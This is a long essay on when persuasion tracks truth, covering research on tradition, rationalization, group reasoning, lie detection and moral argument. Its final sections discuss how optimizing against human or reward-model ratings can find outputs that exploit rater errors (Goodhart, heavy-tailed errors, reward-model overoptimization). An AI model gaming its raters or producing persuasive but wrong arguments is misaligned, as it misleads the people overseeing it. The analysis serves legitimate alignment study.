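A sceptic with good arguments would have been right to reject divination but wrong to reject the tradition in Henrich's best-known example, the preparation of bitter manioc, from his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter manioc is a South American root crop that contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solid part for two days before they bake it. Boiling the roots alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but it leaves cyanide that causes harm over years.

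A woman who wondered what all these steps were for might therefore try leaving most of them out. The food would taste fine, nobody would fall ill that week, and she would save hours of work. Her argument for the shorter method would be hard to answer, but the method would slowly poison her family. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian methods for processing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

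Henrich concludes that people often do better by trusting tradition than by reasoning about it. According to the Nautilus article *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith*, he thinks natural selection favoured those who put faith in inherited practices "over their own intuitions and personal experiences". He adds that people may be better off not knowing that bone divination can't predict the future, since they might otherwise follow intuitions that serve them worse.

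Nobody recorded how the manioc method developed, which weakens the example. Growers could have learned a lot by watching animals that ate the roots, and they bred sweeter varieties, which suggests they knew which qualities they wanted. If they worked out the method by observation over many generations, the example shows that one person's short experiment can mislead, but it doesn't show that reasoning had no part in the tradition.

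Scott Alexander took up the same problem in his 2019 *Book Review* of *The Secret of Our Success*. He remarks that if a clever Inuit or Fuegian had simply reasoned out how to make a good arrow, clever European explorers should have been able to do so too. Two days later, in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, he applied the idea to debate. He had once argued that reasoned debate favours the side that is right, but now he asked whether it favours the wrong side on some questions.

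Alexander thinks this can happen because some arguments are easier to understand than others. At fifteen, he thought minimum wages obviously helped the poor. At twenty, introductory economics had persuaded him that they destroyed jobs. At twenty-five, a couple of studies had changed his mind back, and by thirty he was confused by large reviews that contradicted each other. If the easy arguments on a question mostly point one way and the difficult ones the other, people who study it harder may move away from the truth before they move towards it. He calls such questions "epistemic traps". For someone partway through one, the likelihood ratio is below 1.

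Alexander's main example is socialism in Britain around 1900. Many leading intellectuals favoured it and could point to terrible working conditions. Alexander thinks the first good arguments against central planning came a quarter of a century later, from Hayek and Mises. Many ordinary people opposed socialism because of king, country, God or tradition. Alexander thinks they were right, though he can't tell whether they were lucky or their traditions had somehow adapted to protect them. He acknowledges that the example works only for readers who agree with him about communism. It is also a single case, chosen because the experts turned out to be wrong, so it can't show how often such traps occur.

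The format of a debate can also create a trap. Alexander would pay members of Congress and cabinet secretaries $1 million a year, which he estimates would cost $2 per person, because slightly better decisions would repay the money many times over. He expects to lose that argument on television, because calling him an elitist takes less time than explaining the sums. In a survey he cites, only 9% of Americans wanted to raise Congress's pay. This is a good example of a short argument beating a longer one. It is weaker as an example of falsehood beating truth, because it isn't known whether higher pay would improve decisions.

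One of his remedies is to put less competitive pressure on unpopular ideas. The theory that the Earth goes round the Sun explained less than its rival for a while, but survived because people tolerated it until it improved. In the model above, reducing this pressure amounts to lowering D, which lets a sound minority view spread from a smaller base.

### Arguments for what people already want to believe

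All of these listeners would prefer to be right. Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, considers people who have other reasons for holding a belief, which may comfort them or show loyalty to a group. Even so, people can't believe things at will, and no bribe could make someone sincerely believe that the moon is made of cheese. They need *rationalizations*, Williams's term for reasons that seem to support the belief.

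When many people want to believe the same thing, others can earn money or status by supplying reasons for it. Williams's main example is partisan news. He compares the suppliers to defence lawyers, who vary in skill but all argue for a conclusion someone else has chosen. Competition rewards whoever makes the desired belief easiest to defend, so arguments can keep getting more persuasive without becoming more likely to be right.

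The suppliers rarely need to lie. Williams cites research showing that American newspapers with mostly Democratic readers gave more coverage to Republican scandals, and those with mostly Republican readers gave more to Democratic ones. Suppose each party has ten scandals in a year, and a paper reports nine of one party's and three of the other's. Every story may be accurate, but a reader who trusts the paper will conclude that one party is three times as corrupt, and she could check every story without discovering the problem.

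People's preference for news they agree with is weak evidence for this account, because they may simply trust sources that have seemed right before. Williams therefore relies on other findings. Partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side's arguments, which is odd if all they want is the truth. And when fact-checkers persuade people that a claim favouring their party was false, their support for the party doesn't fall, which suggests that the claim was never the reason for it. Williams calls his article speculative, and most of his evidence comes from American politics, where one vote hardly ever changes what happens to the voter. People have more to lose from a false belief in other settings, such as an engineer deciding whether a fuel tank is safe. Williams also cites evidence of a tipping point beyond which people give up even a cherished opinion because they can no longer justify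 it, so the need for reasons does limit what people can believe, though only loosely.

### Who is left at the end of a long argument

A group can become wrongly certain even if nobody in it wants a particular answer. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) shares an explanation by the economist Philip Trammell. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who are unconvinced leave. The rest hear a second round, some of them leave, and so on. How convincing each person finds an argument depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance.

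Suppose 1,000 people start following a five-step argument, and 30% of those who reach each step leave unconvinced. After the fifth step, 168 remain, all convinced. If the argument were sounder and only 20% left at each step, 328 would remain, again all convinced. Agreement among people who have heard the whole argument is therefore no evidence that it is right. The useful evidence is how many people left, which those who remain may never find out.

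The believers will also feel secure because, whichever step a critic rejected, 70% of the people who reached it accepted it. Each critic therefore seems to have made a mistake that most informed people avoid. Trammell notes that if people chosen at random had to hear the whole argument, most would not be persuaded. A jury works a little like this, since jurors have to stay for the whole case even if they lose interest early.

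In the comments on the post, the LessWrong user Raemon objected that the quality of the critics' replies is also evidence. He had doubted the case that AI is a serious risk, partly because it was complicated enough for a clever arguer to mislead him. Over four years he read the critics, found that many hadn't addressed the main points, and became more confident in the case. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence, but thought the selection effect was so hard to remove that arguments could provide only limited evidence.

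Raemon's approach avoids the mistake of counting believers, but he had to judge the replies himself, and a believer is likely to find replies to his belief weak. Another user, 1a3orn, suggested that a movement whose argument has an implausible early step may even face fewer objections to the later steps, because the people most likely to object have already left.

### Whether argument or experiment did the sorting

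People who hold the cynical view can accept that spaceships fly and still deny that arguments are the reason. Perhaps prediction and experiment separated good ideas from bad, and people then copied what had worked. Ngo's own account of history gives this some support, because in it debate achieved little outside mathematics until people also tested predictions.

Hong and Henrich's explanation of why divination declined fits this quite well. Researchers who run a controlled trial must count failures as well as successes, which removes the bias in what people hear. Most people never examine the trials. They accept what scientists tell them, as their ancestors accepted what diviners told them, but the scientists' methods are better.

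Science also spread partly through force. Military defeat gave China a reason to adopt Western science before most people there had heard the arguments for it. After losing the First Opium War, China's rulers blamed the defeat on British ships and cannon, and began by adopting Western military technology. Western-style schools came later, and by 1919 a mass movement was calling for science and rejecting most of traditional culture.

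But people could learn from controlled trials, as from exploding rockets, only if they accepted them as evidence, and somebody first had to see why a trial is better evidence than a neighbour's story. Alexander passes on a reader's similar observation that the habit of questioning traditions and demanding reasons for them is itself a tradition, about five hundred years old, and that it has put people on the moon. The people who demanded reasons also ran experiments, so the moon landing can't show how much each practice contributed.

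The cynical view is strongest on questions that nobody tests, where even a sound argument may have too little advantage to overcome conformity or compete with what people want to hear. Mathematics is a problem for this view, and Ngo was right to set mathematics apart. Greek mathematicians had no experiments to test their proofs, yet people who follow Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes have agreed with it for more than two thousand years.

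## The view that it depends on whether an answer can be shown to be right

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes convinces people who could never have come up with it. Anyone who knows what a prime number is can check each step without relying on Euclid's authority or other people's opinions. This suggests a third view of persuasion, that the truth has an advantage when someone who has the right answer can show people who missed it that it is right. When nobody can show this, other influences determine what people believe.

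Psychologists call a question *demonstrable* if an answer to it can be shown to be right. In *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986), Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis gave four conditions for this. The people discussing the question must agree on a system for answering it, such as algebra. They need enough information to reach the answer within that system. Those who can't find the answer must know enough to recognise it when somebody else proposes it. And those who have found it need the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

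Finding the area of a circle with a 5-meter radius meets all four conditions in a group that knows some algebra. Choosing which painting should win a prize doesn't meet even the first, because the judges may disagree about whether originality matters more than technique. Most questions fall between these two.

Laughlin found that on mathematics problems "truth wins", meaning that one member with the right answer is enough to persuade the group. On problems whose answers are harder to prove, such as verbal analogies, "truth-supported wins" fits better, where a member with the right answer needs a second who agrees before the others accept it. If one person in five can solve a problem, random groups of five will solve it 67% of the time when one correct member is enough, 26% of the time when it takes two, and 6% of the time by majority vote.

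### Groups and the four-card problem

Much of the evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most pick the E alone, or the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

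The answer is hard to find but easy to explain, so discussion should help a lot. David Moshman and Molly Geil tested this in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), with undergraduates who worked alone or in groups of five or six. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, put the success rates at 10% to 20% for people working alone and 70% to 80% for those who discussed the task. If a group succeeded exactly when at least one member could solve the task alone, those individual rates would predict that 41% to 74% of groups would succeed. The groups' actual success rate was near or above the top of that range, so some of them probably worked out the answer together when no member had it at the start.

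Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found a smaller improvement, from 9% to 50%. When Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how much discussion would help on the task, every group guessed too low, including a group of psychologists who study reasoning.

These results don't prove that arguments persuaded people. Members with the right answer may also have been more confident, and the others may have deferred to their confidence. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) found some evidence for this when they gave pairs of people easy mathematics problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that partner's answer, but when the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still did.

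Trouche and colleagues therefore tested arguments without any signs of confidence. They gave 42 students in Paris problems such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the right one is 5. Each student then read a printed justification by an earlier participant, without phrases like "it's obvious". Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases. Students with the right answer who read an argument for a wrong one switched in none of 35 cases.

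This overstates the truth advantage, because students who had solved the problem were probably harder to mislead than those who hadn't. A later experiment by the same researchers allows a fairer comparison. It used this puzzle: Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

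After reading one argument for each answer, 21 of the 50 people who had started with the common wrong answer switched to the right one. The researchers then gave other people the same two arguments with a version that asked whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which made "cannot be determined" correct. Only one of the 26 people who had started with "cannot be determined" changed her mind. So the same argument for "yes" was about eleven times as persuasive when it was valid. With a likelihood ratio of 11, a listener's agreement would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 92%, but this figure is very uncertain because only one person changed her mind in the second version.

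In a larger experiment with the first version of the puzzle, people who were very sure of the wrong answer were about as likely to give it up as people who were less sure.

Ninety-eight Swiss students then tried the puzzle, first alone and afterwards in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups that included someone who had already solved it adopted that person's answer, even though in five of them the other members all agreed on a different one. In four of the 11, another member was more confident than the solver.

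The researchers excluded another group that didn't adopt the right answer, although a member had it. Its members followed the logic but objected that "married" and "not married" don't cover everyone, since a widower might be neither. They hadn't agreed on a system for answering the question, so even a logic puzzle can fail to meet Laughlin and Ellis's first condition.

### How a correct answer spreads

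A village can keep consulting a useless oracle for centuries because people copy each other. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) asked whether a correct argument could also spread through a population when most people start out confidently wrong.

They seated 226 students in Lyon in 12 groups averaging 19 people. In half of the groups, students could talk to their neighbours about the problem of the bat and the ball or the one about Paul and Linda. In the other half, they could only look at their neighbours' answers. Correct answers spread quickly in the groups that talked, in one case from only 2 of 14 students. Students who could only look improved no faster than they had when working alone. But in one of the groups that talked, nobody had the right answer before the discussion or at the end of it.

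In a second experiment, the researchers passed the argument about Linda along a chain. Each participant read an argument written by someone in the previous round who had started out wrong and changed their mind. After eight rounds the argument was as convincing as at the start. People were reconstructing it rather than memorising it. When they read only a cryptic fragment, to the effect that Linda's marital status didn't matter, fewer of them changed their minds, but 69% of those who did then wrote out the full argument.

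The researchers passed on only complete and correct arguments, so the chain doesn't show how common the right answer would become if people passed on whatever they liked. They used a simple model to find out. Suppose 10% of each generation solve the problem unaided, and half of the others learn the solution well enough to pass it on if they hear at least one correct argument. If p is the share who know the solution and each person hears n arguments from the previous generation, the next share is

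p' = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The share settles at 18% if everyone hears one argument and at 53% if everyone hears four. In the previous section's model of conformity, a sound form of argument died out if too few people used it at the start. That can't happen here because people keep rediscovering the solution, much as Mill hoped.

Conformity had no effect in these experiments. Claidière and colleagues told some participants that 45 of 50 earlier people had given the right answer, and none of those who had it wrong switched. When the experimenters announced the correct answer on their own authority, without the argument, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, compared with 78% when they also gave the argument. But most of the people who accepted it on authority alone couldn't explain it. When other participants heard secondhand that the experimenters had given this answer,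 only 4 of 28 were convinced.

This counts against the view that conformity decides most of what people believe. However, the participants were strangers earning 50 cents for a puzzle, and they had nobody to please. They could also work out the answer from the facts they were given, whereas a Yi villager has no such facts from which to work out whether the cracks in a sheep's shoulder blade predict anything.

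### When a demonstration doesn't convince

Even when an answer can be proved right, the person who has it can fail to persuade others. Trouche and colleagues gave three arithmetic problems to 151 French ten-year-olds. On two of the problems, groups in which somebody had the right answer adopted it 14 times out of 15. On the third, they did so only 8 times out of 13, and the most confident child had about as much influence as the child who was right.

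That third problem was a version of an old puzzle about a horse trader. A man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He has made $20, as anyone can check by adding up what he paid and what he received. But many people think he made $10, because he seems to lose $10 when he buys the horse back for more than he sold it for. The wrong answer also has arithmetic to support it, so a child who hears both explanations may not see which one is right.

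People may also lack a concept that the correct argument relies on. Levin and Druyan (1993) found that discussion made children worse at a physics problem that required distinguishing how fast something moves from how fast it rotates. Trouche and colleagues suggest that, for children who didn't know this distinction, the arguments for the wrong answer may have been more sensible. This is a small version of what Scott Alexander called an epistemic trap, and adults could be in the same position on a question whose key concept nobody has thought of yet.

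Showing that an answer is wrong is often easier than showing that it is right. In Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, people working alone or in groups of four tried to discover a hidden rule about playing cards, such as "even Diamonds and odd Hearts" (Collins's example in *Group deliberation*). Groups did as well as the best of four individuals at rejecting rules that the cards contradicted, but only as well as the second-best at finding the correct rule. One card can prove a rule wrong, but several rules may fit all the cards seen so far, and then nobody can prove which is correct.

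People must also be willing to speak and listen. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that when only one group member had the right answer, that person often kept quiet if they weren't confident. Nate Meikle, who studies teams at work, says in the University of Kansas article *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022) that he himself might care more about pleasing his boss than about getting the right answer. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to help most when people want the same outcome but disagree.

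Most of these comparisons are between different problems, which could differ in more than demonstrability. Hopthrow and Hulbert (2005), in *The Effect of Group Decision Making on Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, varied demonstrability within one kind of problem. Groups of six faced a situation in which each person could gain by being selfish, but all would do better if everyone cooperated. Fewer groups decided to cooperate when the experimenters changed the instructions and incentives to make the case for cooperating harder to demonstrate. This is evidence that demonstrability affects what persuades people, but not that it favours the truth, since cooperating isn't a correct answer in the way that 5 cents is.

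### Lies, repetition and popular mistakes

An honest person suspected of lying often has no way to prove that they are telling the truth. The theory therefore predicts that people will be bad at telling lies from truths, and they are. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges without special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.15, so learning that a judge believed a statement would raise its probability of being true from 50% to about 54%.

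Judges can't tell when they are doing well, either. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) found a correlation of 0.04 between people's confidence and their accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero. Practice doesn't seem to help, since experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*.

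People may fail to catch lies because they look for the wrong signs, such as a liar who won't meet their eyes, or because liars give away very little. Hartwig and Bond's *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) compared the two explanations and found that the shortage of signs was the bigger problem. This fits the theory, because even an excellent judge can't recognise the truth if nothing in front of her reveals it. Outside the laboratory she may find a receipt or a witness, which makes some lies easier to prove.

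About half of the statements in these studies were lies, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examined the consequences of that choice. Lies probably make up a much smaller share of what people hear in everyday life. If nine statements in ten were honest, judges who believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies would be right 60% of the time, but they would be right 90% of the time if they believed everything.

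Repetition also makes claims more convincing, whether or not they are true. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate how likely various plausible statements were to be true, on three occasions two weeks apart. Students gave repeated statements higher ratings over time, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found it even for falsehoods that contradicted what participants knew. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

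Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (2010), argue that it can be reasonable to judge a statement true because it is easy to process. They use Bayes' rule to show that ease of processing is a reliable sign of truth if most of the statements a person has come across are true.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones, and a woman has heard 100 of them, of which 80 were true. A true statement then has an 8% chance of being familiar to her and a false one has a 2% chance, so familiarity has a likelihood ratio of 4. If only 40 of the 100 had been true, the ratio would be 4% to 6%, or 0.67, and she should trust a statement less for being familiar. The feeling of ease would be the same in both cases, so it wouldn't tell her which one she was in. Anyone who wants her to believe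 something false can also repeat it to her until it feels easy.

Groups have a similar problem on questions of general knowledge. According to Science News' *Two heads sometimes better than one*, the psychologist Asher Koriat found that following the most confident member of a group of two or three often works well. Confident answers tend to be popular, and popular answers are usually right. When the popular answer is wrong, following the most confident member leads the group to the wrong answer.

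Whether an answer can be shown to be right depends on what people can look up or test, as well as on the question itself. Suppose three friends think the capital of Australia is Sydney and a fourth knows it is Canberra. She can't prove it from anything the others already believe, and they may well outvote her. But if one of them has a phone, she can look it up and show them in a few seconds.

### Moral and philosophical arguments

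Nobody can look up whether it is wrong to eat meat. People who disagree about it often also disagree about what would count as a good reason, so the question fails the first of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. If their theory is right, persuasion should follow truth least closely on moral and philosophical questions.

This is difficult to test because there is no answer key, but researchers can at least study what changes people's minds. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia analysed 3,051 debates from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and mark any reply that changes their mind. A language model labelled the methods used in each reply. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to succeed, and those that directly challenged the poster's assumptions were less likely to. Using logic and evidence was associated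 with slightly less success.

Freeborn and colleagues warn against reading much into this last result. People had checked only some of the labels, and the model may have recorded that a reply mentioned evidence even if the reply used it badly.

They also think that concession can do more than flatter. In one debate, a poster argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job was better than an enjoyable one with low pay. One reply began by telling him what was wrong with his reasoning, and didn't persuade him. Another persuaded him by agreeing that money matters up to a point, then arguing that it matters less beyond that. Once both people accepted that there was such a point, they could discuss where it lay. Concession may therefore help create the shared system that a demonstration needs, although it would help someone arguing for a false conclusion just as much.

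In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), the computer scientist Wei Dai considers several accounts of what philosophy is, including one on which it is a slow but general way to approach questions for which people have no established method. On this account, philosophical debates can go on indefinitely because somebody can always raise another consideration. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), he worries that people's values may be unreliable in situations far outside their experience. An AI sincerely trying to help could then come up with moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

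Ordinary training could produce such an AI without anyone intending it. If developers asked professional philosophers to grade a model's arguments, the model would learn to write whatever convinces philosophers. A mistaken moral principle might never cause an obvious failure, as a mistaken rocket design does when the rocket explodes, and people who had accepted the principle could make permanent decisions based on it. Formal proof helps with only part of the problem, since philosophers would still have to judge the premises.

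People also have reasons to doubt the intuitions they use to judge moral premises. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain *evolutionary debunking arguments* with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she once took a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has any reason to hold it. Debunkers say that natural selection acted like the pill, giving people moral beliefs that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true.

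Boudry and Vlerick's reply to Plantinga helps less here. Someone with false beliefs about snakes may well get bitten, but it is hard to think of a similar penalty for being wrong about what is good. A belief that one should favour one's own children would spread whether or not it was true.

Some debunking arguments target particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism, but not concern for everyone's good. François Jaquet argues that evolution undermines the tendency to put humans above other animals. If these arguments succeed, people can correct the undermined values by relying on the values that remain. Joyce and Sharon Street make arguments that apply to moral beliefs in general. Dale and Saad describe an extreme version on which the values people hold are so mistaken that people can't correct them, because any judgement about how to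 do so would be equally suspect.

They consider the broad arguments the least plausible. If an argument implies that a large share of someone's beliefs are unfounded, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than the beliefs. Street avoids the sceptical conclusion by holding that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, roughly as the rules of etiquette do, so there is no separate truth that evolution could have led people away from. But debunking arguments are themselves philosophical arguments, and people can be wrong about which of them are sound. Dale and Saad imagine an engineer whose values are correct, but who has misleading evidence that a debunking argument against them succeeds. It seems she shouldn't build those values into an AI.

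A more hopeful response is that people can find some of their moral mistakes by checking whether their beliefs are consistent. The philosopher John Rawls described a process of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together, which he called *reflective equilibrium*. Suppose someone believes that only beings who can reason matter morally, that newborn babies can't reason, and that newborn babies matter. These three beliefs can't all be true. Even people who share none of her values can show her this, so at least this kind of moral mistake can be demonstrated, like the mistake in the puzzle about Linda.

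But the demonstration doesn't show her which belief to give up. Three beliefs can be true or false in eight combinations, and she has ruled out only one. She might decide that animals matter after all, or that babies don't. She will probably drop whichever belief feels least certain, but the debunkers distrust that feeling, and a skilled persuader could change it. Two people who began with the same beliefs and reflected equally carefully might reach different but equally consistent conclusions just because they heard the arguments in a different order.

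History doesn't settle how well reflection works either. Most people now think that those who came to oppose slavery were correcting a terrible mistake, and arguments about consistency were part of the case against it. The turn against slavery is the best example of moral argument leading people towards the truth. But people today judge it by the values that prevailed, and anyone convinced by a mistaken argument would also think they had made progress.

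## The view that listeners are reliable only up to a certain pressure

Human persuaders, such as politicians, diviners and students working on a logic puzzle, can try out only so many arguments before they have to speak. Yudkowsky thinks listeners' reliability depends on this limit. He believes people can tell good arguments from bad, since their standards work for building spaceships, but he expects this ability to fail against a machine that searches much harder for arguments than any human does.

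In the comments under his post, Ngo imagines an AI that outputs English sentences. A human operator rates each one from 1 to 100 for how good, valuable and useful it seemed, and the AI chooses every sentence to get the highest rating it can. This is much like RLHF without a reward model.

Yudkowsky sets aside most of the ways such a machine could go wrong. He supposes that it has exactly the goal its designers intended, although he thinks achieving this is at least 90% of the difficulty in real life. He also supposes that it doesn't plan beyond the current sentence and can't seize control of the ratings. He still expects it to fail, because some sentences seem better than they are, and a search for the highest ratings will find them.

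Yudkowsky expects human judgement to be only about as robust as it had to be against human persuaders, because it evolved in a contest between persuaders and listeners. But the machine is useful only if people rate its sentences above those a human would write, and to find such sentences it must search harder than a human does. He is nearly certain that a strong enough search would "break" the operator, in ways nobody could understand in advance. He suspects that Twitter already selects ideas for their effect on people more strongly than anything did a thousand years ago.

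*Search pressure* is how hard a process looks for outputs that score highly on a proxy. Yudkowsky illustrates its effect with early search engines. Pages that repeated the word "omelet" tended to be about omelettes, so counting the word was a good way to find recipes. Then spammers filled pages selling Viagra with "omelet omelet omelet". Nobody had written such pages before search engines gave them a reason to, so no test on the existing web would have revealed the problem.

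### How much of a high rating is error

Yudkowsky splits an output's rating U into its true value V and an error D:

U = V + D

Choosing the output with the highest rating favours a high V, but it also favours a high D. The simplest case to work out is one in which V and D are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero. Call their variances a and b. For an output with rating u, the probability that its true value is v is proportional to

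exp(−v² / 2a) × exp(−(u − v)² / 2b)

The first factor reflects how common the value v is, and the second how common an error of u − v is. The product is largest where v/a = (u − v)/b. It is also a bell curve, so its peak is its average, which gives

expected V = u × a / (a + b)

On average, true value and error therefore contribute to a high rating in proportion to their variances. If both variances are 1, an output rated 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. If the error variance is 10 and the value variance is still 1, an output rated 11 has an expected true value of only 1.

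Suppose the machine writes 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest rating, a method called *best-of-n*. In the second case, ratings have a variance of 11 and a standard deviation of about 3.3. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen output has a rating of about 8.3. Its expected true value is 8.3/11, or 0.76, which means about 91% of its rating is error. With 10,000 outputs, the highest rating rises to 12.8 and the expected true value to 1.16.

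With more search, anyone who took the ratings at face value would get further from the truth, but the true value would still rise, so more search is always better than less. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, the formula alone doesn't support his conclusion. For search to do harm, the errors have to be worse behaved than the formula assumes.

### When harder search makes the output worse

Errors can do this if they are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. With normal errors, a very high rating is hard to reach unless the true value is also high. With heavy-tailed errors, the most likely explanation for a very high rating is one huge error, so the rating is weak evidence of the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of the true value and have a much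 heavier tail than the true value does, selecting for ever higher ratings eventually gives outputs no better than average. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Search can also do harm if errors are concentrated among bad outputs. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n can then do worse than choosing at random, even when the errors are normally distributed.

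The table below shows the winner's expected true value in three invented cases. In the first, errors are independent and normal with a variance of 10, as above. In the second, ratings are exactly right except that one output in 1,000 contains a trick that adds at least 10 points. Half of the tricks add more than 20, a quarter more than 40, and so on. In the third, most outputs have an error variance of 1, but one in 100 is a strange output with a true value of −2 and an error variance of 25.

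| Outputs to choose from | Independent normal errors | Rare, enormous errors | Large errors on bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

With 100 outputs or fewer, the first judge looks like the worst of the three, so someone who tested them only at that level would reject the one judge who stays reliable under more pressure. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a flaw affecting only the top-scoring 0.1% of outputs is almost undetectable until the search covers about 1,000 of them. No test can therefore show that a judge is safe against a search larger than the test.

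Yudkowsky's near-certainty therefore depends on what human errors look like at the extremes, which these theorems leave open. He expects the bad kind because the brain is complicated and poorly understood. He compares it to a computer with an unknown security flaw. Random inputs might not trigger the flaw before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker can construct one that does. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much searching it would take to find an argument that fools a human judge.

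The penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its starting point may not help either. They usually measure the distance by *KL divergence*, which depends on how much more or less likely each output has become. Suppose a model starts with a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an output that scores a million points by mistake, and training raises that chance to one in 10,000. Its average score goes up by 100. Its behaviour is the same as before 99.99% of the time, so the KL divergence is only about 0.002, roughly a hundredth of the divergence from picking the better of two outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can always reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little divergence. Best-of-n is less exposed because it can choose such an output only if one turns up among its samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM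 Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for one broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

Tests on real reward models have been fairly reassuring. When Kwa and colleagues used a reward model called Starling to score 16,000 texts by a chatbot, the scores were close to normally distributed, and a deliberate search for texts with extreme scores found only modest ones. But the thin tails of such a distribution protect against search only if the reward model's errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task. The top-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than average in 59 of the 65 combinations, and the six exceptions all involved writing computer programs. One exception was a Starling model of the same size as the one Kwa and colleagues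 used. Picking the program it scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than picking at random.

### The curves for over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly. As the search got stronger, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores for those answers rose at first and then fell.

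Two formulas fitted the large model's score R. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α reflects the early gains and β the damage from further search. In the first formula, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so if the score peaked when choosing the best of 100 answers, choosing the best of about five million would be no better than taking a single answer. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The damage at a given distance was smaller with larger reward models, and more comparisons also helped.

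Gao and colleagues derived the same formula for expected value as Yudkowsky, and pointed out that independent normal errors can't produce a fall. They think most of the fall came from answers unlike those the reward models had learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra words no longer help. Much the same thing happened with the omelette pages.

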